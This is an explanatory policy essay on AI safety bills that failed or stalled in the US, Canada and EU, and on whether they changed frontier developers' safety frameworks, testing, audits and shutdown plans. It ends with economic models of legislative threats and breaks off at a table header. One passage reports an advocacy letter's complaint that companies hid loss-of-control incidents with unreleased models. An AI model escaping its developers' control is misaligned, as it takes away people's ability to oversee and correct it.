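# How AI bills that failed or stalled still shaped developer safety practices

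## The bills that did not pass and the practices they aimed at

Since 2023, legislators in the United States, Canada and the European Union have written bills that would require AI companies to test their most capable models for dangerous abilities, publish the results and let outsiders check the work. Few of these bills have become law. Over the same years, the companies adopted many of the practices anyway, publishing safety policies, releasing test results alongside new models and signing public pledges. The question is which of these practices would look different today without the bills. A company may adopt a practice because it expects a law, because it hopes to make one unnecessary, or for reasons unrelated to legislation, such as lawsuits, customers or staff concerns.

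Unpassed bills include those that a governor vetoed, sponsors withdrew or opponents blocked, as well as those that lapsed or are still pending. The most relevant companies are the frontier developers, which train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

### How a bill fails

California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill on catastrophic risks from large AI models, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. A vetoed bill has had more chance to affect companies than one that never left committee, because by the time of a veto they have read the final text, lobbied over it and had reason to work out what compliance would take.

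Lapsing is more common. Each US Congress lasts two years, and a bill unfinished by the end has to start over. The Artificial Intelligence Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act, by Senators John Thune and Amy Klobuchar, cleared a Senate committee in 2024 and lapsed in January 2025. Aides told Roll Call that the senators' new draft builds on that bill (*AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails*, 2026). Canada's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act also lapsed in January 2025, when the parliamentary session ended.

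In February 2025, the European Commission, which proposes EU legislation, announced the withdrawal of its AI Liability Directive, saying that it foresaw no agreement. The Commission had proposed the directive in 2022 to make it easier for people harmed by AI to win damages.

In December 2023, Senator Josh Hawley tried to pass the No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act by unanimous consent, which lets the US Senate pass a bill without a recorded vote if no senator objects. The bill would have exposed companies to lawsuits over what their generative AI produces. Senator Ted Cruz objected, and the bill never got a vote.

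Many bills stall while waiting for a floor vote. In September 2025, Hawley and Senator Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill for federal testing of advanced AI. A year later, they were still pressing congressional leaders to hold a vote on their AI bill, as Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*. Even bills that clear committee may not get a vote, because leaders control floor time. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, found that none of the eleven had reached the House floor by mid-September.

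### What companies would have to do

Developers rarely publish what safety practices cost, so any ranking has to be based on the staff, computing time and delay each one involves.

Most of these bills centre on the safety framework, a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does when a model reaches them. A typical framework names a few dangers, such as help with building a biological weapon, sets a threshold for each, and lists the safeguards that must be in place before release. Safety staff draft it and senior executives approve it. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) compared bills in California, New York and Michigan and found that all three would make large developers publish such a document, covering risk assessment, mitigation and security. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the think tank CSIS, describes an emerging consensus on this requirement.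 Frameworks are easy to write, which helps explain the agreement. Following one may be harder, because a developer whose model crosses a threshold may have to wait for new safeguards while a competitor releases its own model.

A system card, which some companies call a model card, is the document a developer publishes with a model to report its tests, risks and safeguards. It, too, is fairly cheap to produce if the tests already exist, but the tests are expensive. Specialists in virology or computer security write tasks, and engineers run the model on them, sometimes with its safeguards switched off to learn what it could do for someone who bypassed them. Much of this work must be repeated for each major model. It also conflicts with the release schedule, because an early version may lack abilities that the final one has, and testing the final version takes time just when the company wants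 to release it.

Incident reporting needs a definition of an incident, a person who decides whether an event meets it, and a deadline. California's 2025 law SB 53 generally gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state. Filing the report takes little work, but noticing the incident requires logs and monitoring, including for models that only the company's own staff use. In a September 2026 letter to Senate leaders, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other organisations complained, among other things, that companies had not been fully transparent about loss-of-control incidents with unreleased models.

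An "outside audit" can involve very different amounts of work. Illinois legislators wrote a requirement that an independent auditor review whether a developer follows its own policies, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026). An auditor can do much of that with documents and interviews, and a company with an undemanding policy will pass easily. Evaluating the model itself takes far more work, because the auditor needs technical access, sometimes to versions without safeguards, and the security precautions that go with it.

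Whistleblower protection costs a company little. The company sets up a channel for safety concerns, promises not to punish people who use it, and removes contract terms that would silence them. But it also gives up some control over what outsiders learn, which may be one reason to want the protection in law. ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* faulted a federal bill of July 2026 for giving whistleblowers no way to report violations.

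Shutdown capability means being able to stop a training run, or every copy of a model that the developer controls. If the model runs only on the developer's servers, this mostly requires engineering, drills and a decision about who may give the order. A developer that has released a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, cannot recall the copies that other people have downloaded. Carrying out a shutdown would be more disruptive than preparing for one, because every customer would lose the service at once.

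A separate group of bills, mostly about chatbots, covers protections for minors. These protections include age checks, parental controls, limits on sexual or self-harm content, and referral to crisis services. They require work for as long as the product runs. Age checks mistake some adults for minors and may require sensitive data, and restrictions can reduce use.

State laws now cover some of the practices that the unpassed bills aimed at. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports that California, New York and Illinois have enacted rules on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. A large developer that publishes a safety framework in late 2026 is therefore doing what California law already requires. Practices that developers adopted before these laws, or that the laws leave out, are better evidence of the unpassed bills' influence.

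### The federal bills in December 2026

By September 2026, members of Congress had introduced dozens of bills to regulate or promote AI, according to *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (Bullis, 2026). None of the main frontier safety bills had become law by early December, partly because of resistance from national leaders. Roll Call quoted House Speaker Mike Johnson as saying that the companies "can self-regulate" and President Donald Trump as calling the issue a "hoax".

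The Hawley-Blumenthal bill would have the Energy Department set up a programme to test advanced AI and evaluate its risks, including loss of control. Hawley told Roll Call that the administration was already doing some of this informally and that the bill would make sure it continued. A bill from Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran would require a "kill switch" in powerful frontier models and let the Department of Homeland Security order shutdowns. Senator John Kennedy also has a kill-switch bill, and Senator Mark Warner has a bill for an AI Safety Board.

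Thune, the Senate majority leader, has been negotiating a broader bill with Klobuchar and Cruz. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described its terms based on unnamed sources, since the senators had published no text. Developers would owe a duty of care, requiring them to design products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. The commerce secretary might also gain the power to ask for proof of reasonable precautions, according to *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (Reuters, 2026). The draft included federal preemption, which would override state laws on the same subject. On 29 September, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported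 that the talks were at a standstill. Cruz said any committee action would have to wait for the lame-duck session between the November election and the new Congress.

In the House, the FRONTIER Act changed a good deal within a few months. It began as the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft of nearly 300 pages that drew heavy criticism for preempting state law, according to the policy newsletter Policy Gradients. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the shorter FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026 (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). It would have applied to any company that had trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, including those used for later substantial modifications (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *Section-by-Section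 Summary*, 2026). Developers would have had to produce model cards, risk-management frameworks and incident reports and undergo independent audits, with duties that varied by the developer's size (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). The July bill would still have overridden some state laws on AI development for three years.

Trahan released a summary of an updated version on 19 November (Targeted News Service). Obernolte is not formally a sponsor of the new version. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compared it with two newer proposals, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up an evaluation regime and let the government block dangerous models. None would preempt stronger state laws, a large change from the July text.

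The bills differ in how much the government would do itself. Trahan's bill sets no binding federal safety standards and relies on independent organisations to verify what developers do. The MONITOR Act also uses independent verifiers but adds licensing, so a developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model. Schiff introduced it on 3 December, according to a release carried by Targeted News Service. In September, Schiff (2026) had said in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* that independent monitors inside AI companies were one of the most promising suggestions. Licensing is an old idea in this debate, and according to CSIS, OpenAI once openly advocated it for powerful models.

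The SAFE AI Act is the most demanding of the three and the only one with sponsors from both parties. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline on 19 November and a discussion draft about two weeks later. Their announcement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), lists safety frameworks, incident reporting, civil penalties and emergency authority to stop dangerous models, and calls the bill a floor for state law. Hashim and colleagues report that under the draft, government evaluators would work inside the companies and test models before internal as well as public use. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing body, could limit how fast a developer's capabilities grow and require meaningful human oversight of AI research. Most of this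 would take effect only after 18 months, so not before mid-2028 even if Congress passed the bill at once.

The late-autumn proposals will almost certainly not pass before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, when every pending bill lapses. They are better read as opening positions for the next Congress, and they give companies a text to study and some reason to expect it to return.

The table lists the main bills that did not pass, including Senator Bernie Sanders's proposal to ban superintelligence (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*).

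| Bill and first date | Place | What it would have meant for developers | Outcome or status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, June 2022 | Canada | Assess and reduce risks from high-impact systems | Lapsed, January 2025 |
| AI Liability Directive, September 2022 | European Union | Easier damages claims; court-ordered disclosure of evidence | Commission announced withdrawal, February 2025 |
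| No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act, June 2023 | US Senate | Lawsuits over generative AI output | Cruz objected, December 2023; lapsed, January 2025 |
| AI Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act, November 2023 | US Senate | Transparency reports and risk assessments for higher-risk systems | Cleared committee, 2024; lapsed, January 2025 |
| SB 1047, February 2024 | California | Safety protocols, audits, shutdown capability, whistleblower protection | Newsom vetoed it, September 2024 |
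| AB 1064, February 2025 | California | Limits on companion chatbots for minors | Newsom vetoed it, October 2025 |
| AI Transparency Act, June 2025 | Michigan | Published safety and security protocols | Not among the three enacted state frontier laws in October 2026 |
| AI Risk Evaluation Act (Hawley-Blumenthal), September 2025 | US Senate | Federal testing of advanced AI | Pending |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | US House | Frameworks, model cards, audits, incident reports | Trahan issued a revised version, November 2026 |
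| Lieu-Moran bill, 2026 | US House | Kill switch; federal shutdown orders | Pending |
| Thune-Klobuchar-Cruz draft, 2026 | US Senate | Duty of care; possible block on release | Talks at a standstill, late September 2026 |
| Sanders bill, September 2026 | US Senate | Permanent ban on superintelligence; new federal AI department | Pending |
| SAFE AI Act, November 2026 | US House | Government testing inside companies; binding standards; liability | Discussion draft |
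| MONITOR Act, December 2026 | US Senate | Licence before release; independent verification | Pending |

The causes of outside audits are hard to separate. Illinois has a law on them, and Trahan's and Schiff's bills would extend independent checks nationally. Hashim and colleagues report that a White House body called the SI Force has also told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December 2026. If a developer signs a contract with an auditor that month, a bill introduced on 3 December is unlikely to be the reason. Hawley's bill is also an unlikely reason for the testing he wants to put into law, since by his own account some of it was happening without the bill.

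## What it takes to show that a bill changed a company's practice

A bill shaped a company's practice if, without the bill, the company would have adopted the practice later, in a weaker form or not at all. Nobody can observe what the company would have done otherwise, so researchers have to estimate it from what other companies did, the order of events and what people inside the company wrote at the time.

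If a bill leads a company to produce a safety framework three months earlier, it has shaped the company's practice, though far less than if the company would never have written one without the bill. It also matters whether the practice is publishing a framework or following it. *Indicator Frontier AI Safety Commitments AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2025), a comparison of leading developers by the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, reports that the extent of implementation was unclear for some companies that had published frameworks. Evidence that a bill led a company to publish a framework therefore doesn't show that the bill made any model safer.

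### Coincidence, common causes and borrowing

A company that changes a policy will usually do so while some AI bill is pending, even if the bill had no influence on the change. Large developers release new models often and revise their policies along the way, and since 2023 an AI bill has nearly always been pending somewhere.

A common cause is harder to rule out. Suppose a chatbot gives a teenager dangerous advice and newspapers report it. A legislator writes a bill on parental controls, and the company adds them. The bill and the company's change will be close in time and similar in content because both respond to the same event, and the company might well have acted without the bill. General alarm about AI can likewise lead legislators to write bills and developers to write safety policies.

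Influence can also run from the company to the bill. This reverse influence occurs when legislators write what leading companies already do into their text. Existing practice is some evidence that a requirement is feasible, and a company will struggle to object to something it already does. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) similarly argue in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that one developer's commitment to a measure is evidence against claims that the measure is impractical or premature. Anyone who judges only by how closely a bill resembles company practice will mistake reverse influence for an effect of the bill.

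### Five tests

Five kinds of evidence can separate these explanations: when the practice changed, whether it matches an unusual feature of the bill, the reasons given for the change, how companies the bill would have covered compare with those it would not have, and what happened after the bill died. A finding supports the bill's influence only to the extent that it would have been less likely without the bill.

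**Timing** is the easiest test to apply, but it is much better at ruling out a bill's influence than at establishing it, because a company cannot respond to a bill before anyone has proposed it. The relevant date is when the company began work, which may be well before it published anything. In a July 2024 letter to a California Assembly committee, Anthropic (2024) recalled that its leaders, including its chief executive, had drafted and refined its safety framework "over a number of months". A framework published a week after a bill was almost certainly under way before the bill appeared. If the gap is a year, the framework may be a response, but with so many bills pending, the order of events alone proves little about the influence of any one of them.

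**A match with something peculiar to the bill** is stronger evidence. Many people could independently decide that AI companies should test for biological weapons risks, but few would independently choose the same unusual deadline, numerical threshold or defined term. For example, the July 2024 text of SB 1047 gave developers 72 hours to report a safety incident. If a developer had promised that summer to report incidents to the state within 72 hours, the match would probably not have been a coincidence. The dates still need to be checked, because the bill's drafters may have taken the detail from a company.

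A mismatch between a bill's requirements and a company's practice can also help show whether the bill influenced that practice. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) reviewed what developers disclosed about dangerous capabilities. The system card for the o1 model gave results from before and after OpenAI applied safeguards. SB 1047 did not explicitly require that comparison, so the bill only weakly explains why OpenAI included it.

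A company's **stated reasons** for changing its practice are the most direct evidence, if they are honest. *Strategies for Increasing Corporate Responsible AI Prioritization* (2024), an interview study of practitioners, gives some idea of what companies say in private. Nearly all the participants raised legal compliance, and one put the possible liability in the billions of dollars. The study also found that companies did more than the law requires, both to prepare for stricter rules and to persuade regulators that self-regulation was enough. Either motive could make a bill effective even if it never passed. But a company may be responding to a general expectation of regulation, so only a statement that names the bill can connect the change to it.

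Public statements can also be self-serving. A company has reason to call its practices voluntary, since admitting that a bill forced a change would support the case for more bills. A bill's sponsor may want credit for changes that would have happened anyway. Budget requests, internal memos from the time and testimony under oath are stronger evidence than either side's public statements, but outsiders rarely see them. Statements against the speaker's interest also deserve extra weight.

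**Comparing companies that a bill would cover with those it would not** is the closest thing here to an experiment. If the covered developers change their practices and similar developers outside the bill do not, general public alarm becomes a less convincing explanation. Similar developers are hard to find, because there are only a few frontier developers and bills tend to cover the largest, which also have the most staff, money and press attention. Location often doesn't separate the two groups, because SB 1047 would have applied to any developer of a large enough model doing business in California, wherever its offices were. The cost threshold separates them better, because the bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train.

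Researchers can also compare companies that faced the same threat. Bowen and colleagues found large differences among developers that SB 1047 was meant to cover. Google's published tests of Gemini 1.5 for dangerous capabilities used only the version with safeguards. Anthropic tested a version of its models that rarely refused requests, but it did not report how well its safeguards worked. Meta disclosed only one vague sentence on biological, chemical and nuclear risks. Because all three companies faced SB 1047, the bill cannot by itself explain these differences.

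**A practice's survival after a bill fails** is easy to misread. If a company abandons a planned practice the week after a veto, the bill was probably the reason for the plan. If the practice continues, the company may never have needed the bill, or it may have needed the bill to start and then found that stopping was more trouble than continuing. It may also expect the bill to return. The test works only until a law on the same subject arrives. For SB 1047, that leaves the year between its veto and Newsom's signing of SB 53 in September 2025, and European rules were already being developed during that year.

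### The spread of safety frameworks

Published safety frameworks are a good case for the tests, because most of the dates are known and SB 1047 would have required every covered developer to have one. Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's sponsor, released an outline in September 2023 and introduced the bill in February 2024. On 15 August an Assembly committee passed a version with significant amendments, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #40*. Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September.

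A second source of pressure appeared halfway through, on 21 May 2024, when the British and South Korean governments announced at the AI Seoul Summit that sixteen companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Four more signed later. The commitments, reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), are voluntary and carry no penalties. Each company promised to publish a framework on severe risks, setting out the thresholds at which a risk would become intolerable and what the company would do as a model approached them. In the extreme case, the company would not develop or deploy the model. The signatories had until the next summit, in Paris, to publish, and the ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) gives the deadline as 10 February 2025.

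| Developer | First published framework | SB 1047 at the time | Seoul commitments at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | September 2023 | Outline released the same month | Eight months away |
| OpenAI | December 2023 | Not yet introduced | Five months away |
| Google DeepMind | May 2024 | Pending | Days away |
| Magic | By July 2024 | Pending | In force |
| Naver | 2024 | Pending until the September veto | Signed in May |
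| Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, Cohere, G42 | February 2025 | Vetoed four months earlier | Deadline month |
| xAI (draft) | February 2025 | Vetoed four months earlier | Deadline month |
| Nvidia | By March 2025 | Vetoed | Around or just after the deadline |

The dates rule out SB 1047 as the origin of the practice. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, introduced the idea in 2023, according to its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Anthropic developed the first framework with METR's help, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026). Wiener's outline came out the same month as Anthropic's policy, but the policy had already taken months to draft. OpenAI also published its framework before there was a bill. Both companies may still have been thinking about regulation in general,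 which was already under discussion in Washington and Brussels.

The later dates fit the Seoul deadline much better than the bill's timeline. At most three of the twelve frameworks appeared between February and September 2024, while SB 1047 could still become law. If the bill had been the main reason to publish, most of them should have appeared then. Seven came out in the first three months of 2025, when the bill had already failed and the Paris summit was imminent. Google DeepMind is the least clear case, because it published about three months after the bill was introduced and only days before the Seoul summit.

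The frameworks' content also does not suggest that SB 1047 shaped them. METR compared the nine newer frameworks with the first three and found broadly the same components, such as capability thresholds, protection of model weights and conditions for halting deployment. The Seoul text includes many of the same components. Two of SB 1047's more distinctive requirements, mandatory outside audits and the ability to shut a model down, are not among METR's nine common elements. The closest element is "accountability", which includes intentions to set up internal or external oversight. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that leading developers' frameworks still sometimes lacked genuinely independent audits.

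The frameworks don't fully match the Seoul commitments either. Only nine of the twelve had capability thresholds in March 2025, and Cohere's dealt mainly with risks to its business customers. In February 2025, The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, concluded that most of the original signatories, including Meta and xAI, had not fully kept the promise. Still, a company that publishes a thin document in the month it is due appears to be trying to meet the deadline.

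Companies' statements at the time support the same reading, though not very strongly. In its July 2024 letter, Anthropic described the existing frameworks as voluntary and noted that sixteen companies had promised at Seoul to publish them. But Anthropic was then asking legislators to loosen the bill, and showing that companies were acting without one helped its case. METR, which had less at stake, reported that IBM and Samsung had published similar documents in response to the Seoul commitments.

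Comparing companies gives a clearer result. Zhang and colleagues counted twelve developers that had published frameworks by December 2025, all of them among the twenty signatories. The other eight had not kept their promise to publish one. METR's index, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, lists Mistral AI, Inflection AI and Zhipu AI among the companies that had not published. Exposure to SB 1047 is a weaker predictor of which companies published. Magic and Cohere published frameworks even though they were probably too small to meet the bill's cost threshold. Meta and Microsoft, the sort of company the bill was meant for, published none while it was pending.

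However, signing was voluntary, so this comparison probably overstates the effect of the Seoul commitments. A company that already had a framework, or was planning one, could sign with almost no extra work. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* said that developers would publish frameworks "unless they have already done so". Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had frameworks, so the promise to publish changed little there. The companies to examine for an effect are those that had no framework in May 2024.

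The twelve developers still had safety frameworks at the end of 2025, but this adds little evidence that the bill that died in 2024 changed their practice. Some had also filled gaps. Between METR's March and December editions, the number of frameworks that included accountability measures rose from ten to all twelve, and the number with conditions for halting deployment rose from eight to nine. But by December the EU had published its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI and California had enacted SB 53, so these improvements can't reliably be attributed to the earlier bill. The Future of Life Institute likewise linked the fuller frameworks of 2026 to approaching American and European compliance deadlines.

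SB 1047 therefore played a small part at most. It did not cause Anthropic or OpenAI to write a framework, and Google DeepMind would probably have published at about the same time without it. The bill could have influenced the companies that published in 2025 indirectly, by making a softer international pledge more attractive in May 2024. This is plausible for large American developers but less so for several other signatories, such as Naver and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, and it was the British and South Korean governments that secured the pledge. Most of the twelve frameworks would probably exist, with nearly the same dates, if Wiener had never introduced the bill. The tests are weaker at detecting influence on the frameworks' wording or on how seriously staff took them, so some influence there could have gone unnoticed.

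### What a bill can add when it copies existing practice

Wiener provided the best evidence that companies' practices influenced the bill, rather than the reverse. Replying to OpenAI's opposition in August 2024, he wrote that SB 1047 "asks large AI labs to do what they've already committed to doing", in a statement quoted in PYMNTS's *California Senator Responds to OpenAI Opposition to AI Bill*. He had reason to make the bill sound undemanding because he was trying to pass it, but the dates support his claim. Anthropic also described the bill's "safety and security protocols" as similar in spirit to frameworks that several developers had already adopted. The resemblance between the bill and those frameworks is therefore not evidence that the bill shaped them.

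A bill can copy a company's practice faithfully and still change who is bound by it and what happens when someone breaks it. For example, it can let a state attorney general enforce a promise that the company could otherwise reinterpret by itself. This difference may help explain why OpenAI opposed the California bill even though it had published a framework the year before. OpenAI's stated reason, as Brice (2024) reported in *California’s governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill*, was that regulation should be left to the federal government to avoid a patchwork of state laws.

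The largest potential gain from a law was covering more companies. Anthropic (2024) wrote to Newsom on 21 August that some companies still had no framework and others had been vague about theirs. Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI had yet to publish one. A law could have required frameworks from such companies without waiting for them to volunteer, provided that they did business in California and trained large enough models.

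The Seoul commitments suggest that text based on leading companies' practices can change what companies behind them do. According to *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a history of British AI regulation, the commitments drew on the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. They added little to what those three companies were already doing, but they seem to have prompted several others to publish frameworks for the first time. Each company therefore needs its own assessment, because the same text can be shaped by the leaders and still influence the others.

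Precision is a less certain gain. Stelling and colleagues scored the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria, drawn partly from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%, with a median of 18%. Phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" were a large part of the problem, because they make it hard to tell whether a company has kept its word. A developer that adopted all the best practices found among its peers would have scored 54%, so impossible standards don't fully explain the low scores. But SB 1047 would have left most of a framework's details to the developer, and the pressure to be specific would have come from auditors and the prospect of a court examining the document after a catastrophe. Anthropic thought the bill would have a more immediate benefit in making companies honest, since nothing at the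 time stopped them from making misleading statements about their frameworks or test results.

A law would also have been more permanent than a voluntary commitment. The Seoul text lets signatories change their approach if they explain the change publicly, and in February 2026 Anthropic dropped a promise to pause development. SB 1047 would have stopped a covered developer from abandoning its framework, though probably not from rewriting it.

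All of these gains depended on the bill becoming law. While it was pending, it could give lagging companies a reason to act only if they thought it might pass and expected to be worse off waiting than starting early.

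## Why the threat of a law can move a company before any law exists

A company that ignores a pending bill saves itself some work if the bill dies, but if the bill passes, the company may have to do that work in a hurry or live with rules it could have prevented. Legal scholars and economists analysed this kind of gamble well before there were any AI bills, mostly for companies that pollute, and their models give fairly definite predictions about when a company should act.

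### A threat is also an offer

A legislative threat is the prospect of a bill becoming law, when that prospect changes what a company does now. *Legislative Threats* (Halfteck, 2006) treats it as half of a bargain, in which a legislator threatens to enact an unwelcome law unless companies change their conduct, and implicitly promises to drop the law if they do. Halfteck examined ten cases from different policy areas. He counted implicit and anticipatory threats as well as explicit ones, so a company may be responding to a law that nobody has explicitly demanded yet.

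A threat works only if companies believe that the legislator means it and that the law has a good enough chance of passing. According to Halfteck, legislators can make themselves credible by committing to a course in advance, having a reputation for following through, or feeling strongly about the issue. Introducing a bill is a weak commitment, because most bills fail and companies know it. A bill that has cleared a committee or a chamber is a more serious threat, because other legislators have backed it.

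Halfteck disapproved of the practice because a legislator who gets results by threat needs no majority, avoids the executive's veto and leaves the courts no statute to review. He concluded that the long-run damage to democratic accountability outweighs the gains. Those same features allow an unpassed bill to have effects. A sponsor who lacks the votes can still change a company's conduct if the company is unsure whether the bill will pass, and a later veto does not reverse what the company has already done.

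Political scientists use the term "shadow of hierarchy" for much the same idea. Hierarchy here means decisions by legislatures and governments, and the shadow is the effect that their possible decisions have on people making their own rules. *The Shadow of Hierarchy and New Modes of Governance* (Héritier and Lehmkuhl, 2008) introduced a set of European case studies, including one by Héritier and Sandra Eckert on the paper and PVC industries. Héritier and Eckert found that the threat of legislation prompted those industries to regulate themselves. They also found that monitoring by campaign groups was not enough to get the industries' rules carried out without at least a weak continuing threat from government. If AI developers are similar, watchdog groups that grade safety frameworks will have trouble holding companies to them once legislators lose interest.

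Héritier and Lehmkuhl also hypothesised that governments have less control over self-regulation where the technology is complex, where the companies are well organised, and where several authorities with different preferences deal with the same company. All of this applies to frontier AI. Legislators can rarely judge the quality of a developer's tests themselves, and a developer that faces Congress, several states and the European Union can play one off against another.

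Having several legislatures also weakens the promise in Halfteck's bargain. A California senator can offer to withdraw a bill but cannot stop a New York legislator from introducing a similar one, so a company gets less in return for giving way.

### When a substitute pledge pays

A substitute pledge is a voluntary commitment that a company makes so that a law will seem unnecessary or can be put off. Suppose the law would cost the company L. Let p₀ be the odds that it passes if the company makes no pledge, and p₁ the odds if it does. Without the pledge, the company's expected loss is p₀ × L. With it, the company pays the cost of the pledge, c, and still has an expected loss of p₁ × L. The pledge pays if

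c + p₁ × L < p₀ × L, which is the same as c < (p₀ − p₁) × L.

If a law would cost a company $100 million, and a voluntary pledge would cut the chance of it passing from 40% to 20%, the pledge would reduce the company's expected cost from the law by $20 million. The pledge is worth making if it costs less than that. The same calculation works with weeks of delay instead of dollars.

Economists have mostly disagreed about what determines the two odds. *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection* (Segerson and Miceli, 1997) models a regulator who bargains with a polluter. Legislation can follow only if they fail to agree, so an agreement removes the threat. In the notation above, p₁ is zero, and a company facing odds of 0.4 would accept costs of up to 40. With a single firm, the model always contains an agreement that leaves both sides better off. Voluntary agreements can be cheaper than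 legislation because they give the firm more flexibility and reduce administrative costs, and the two sides can share the savings.

Segerson and Miceli found that a firm generally agrees to cut pollution more when legislation is more likely. If the odds are high enough, the agreement can reach the level of cuts that is best for society, though this isn't guaranteed. The finding suggests that companies will pledge more when a bill is likely to pass, and very little when it can barely get a hearing.

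No official who has negotiated with AI developers could bind Congress or the states, so an agreement can't be assumed to end the threat of a law. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) gives a more realistic account, which doesn't require any negotiation. A law comes about when consumers organise to demand it, and organising takes money and effort. Companies can therefore avoid the law by improving their conduct just enough that a campaign is no longer worthwhile. Suppose a law would be worth $50 million to consumers and campaigning for it would cost them $30 million. If companies voluntarily make improvements worth slightly more than $20 million to consumers, the law would add less than $30 million, so consumers have no reason to campaign.

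On this account, substitute pledges should be weaker than the bills they replace, because a company has no reason to offer more than it takes to keep its critics quiet. The public may still be better off. Maxwell and his co-authors identified conditions under which self-regulation benefits both sides, if the money saved on political campaigning counts as a gain. They tested the idea on releases of toxic chemicals, using membership in conservation groups as a proxy for the threat of regulation, and found that companies cut their releases as membership grew. This is suggestive, but conservation-minded people are also customers, neighbours and potential litigants, and companies may have been responding to them in those roles.

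Companies can also reduce the odds of a law, p₀, by lobbying against it. *Voluntary Agreements under Endogenous Legislative Threats* (Glachant, 2003) treats those odds as the outcome of a contest between a green lobby and a polluters' lobby. In the model, a voluntary agreement that improves welfare always emerges, and it is more efficient than the pollution quota the legislature would otherwise impose. But if a developer can cut a bill's odds from 0.4 to 0.2 by spending 10 on lobbyists, it has no reason to make a pledge that costs 15, even though the pledge passes the test above.

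A pledge, then, is not always a sign of a strong threat. In *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, Lyon (2000) considered programmes in which a government offers companies good publicity and a little technical help for meeting environmental goals. Other economists had described such programmes as a cheap way to avoid inefficient regulation. Lyon argued that they may instead be weak tools that governments use when political opposition has made a tax impossible. A government that collects signatures from AI developers because it cannot pass a law would fit this description, and its pledge would be better evidence that the bill was weak than that it influenced developers.

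### When early compliance pays

Early compliance means doing what a bill would require before it is law, because the company expects to have to do it. The company is not trying to change the odds, so only one probability, p, matters. Let k be what the practice costs now, and b the private benefit of having it now rather than later, such as easier sales to cautious customers or a better position in a lawsuit. Adapting late costs more by a proportion r, because the company has to rebuild systems or hire in a rush. A company that acts now pays k − b. A company that waits pays k × (1 + r), but only if the law passes. Acting now is therefore cheaper if

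k − b < p × k × (1 + r).

Suppose a safety practice costs 10 to adopt now and 15 if the company waits until a law requires it, and the bill has a 30% chance of passing. The expected cost of waiting is 0.3 × 15, or 4.5. Adopting the practice early is worthwhile only if its private benefit to the company exceeds 5.5, so the company's own reasons have to cover more than half the cost, with the threat of the bill covering the rest.

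If there is no private benefit, the condition reduces to p > 1 ÷ (1 + r), so with r at 0.5 the chance of the bill becoming law must be better than two in three. Few AI safety bills have ever looked that likely to pass. An unpassed bill should therefore prompt early compliance mainly with practices that companies already half wanted or that are very expensive to add later. If retrofitting would triple the cost, any chance above one in three is enough. Logging and security for model weights may be expensive to retrofit, because engineers find them easier to build into a system than to add to one that is already running. A safety framework costs about the same to write at almost any time.

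Uncertainty about the final text makes early compliance less attractive. Sponsors amend bills, sometimes heavily, and work done for one version may not satisfy the next. If only half the early work would count under the final law, the right-hand side in the example falls from 4.5 to 2.25, and the private benefit has to exceed 7.75. Companies should therefore start with the requirements that appear in every draft and in bills from several legislatures.

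The odds affect the two conditions differently. The table uses the same costs as before: 100 for the law, 10 for the practice, and 50% more for adapting late.

| Situation | Odds without a pledge | Odds with a pledge | Most a company would pay for a pledge | Private benefit that early compliance needs |
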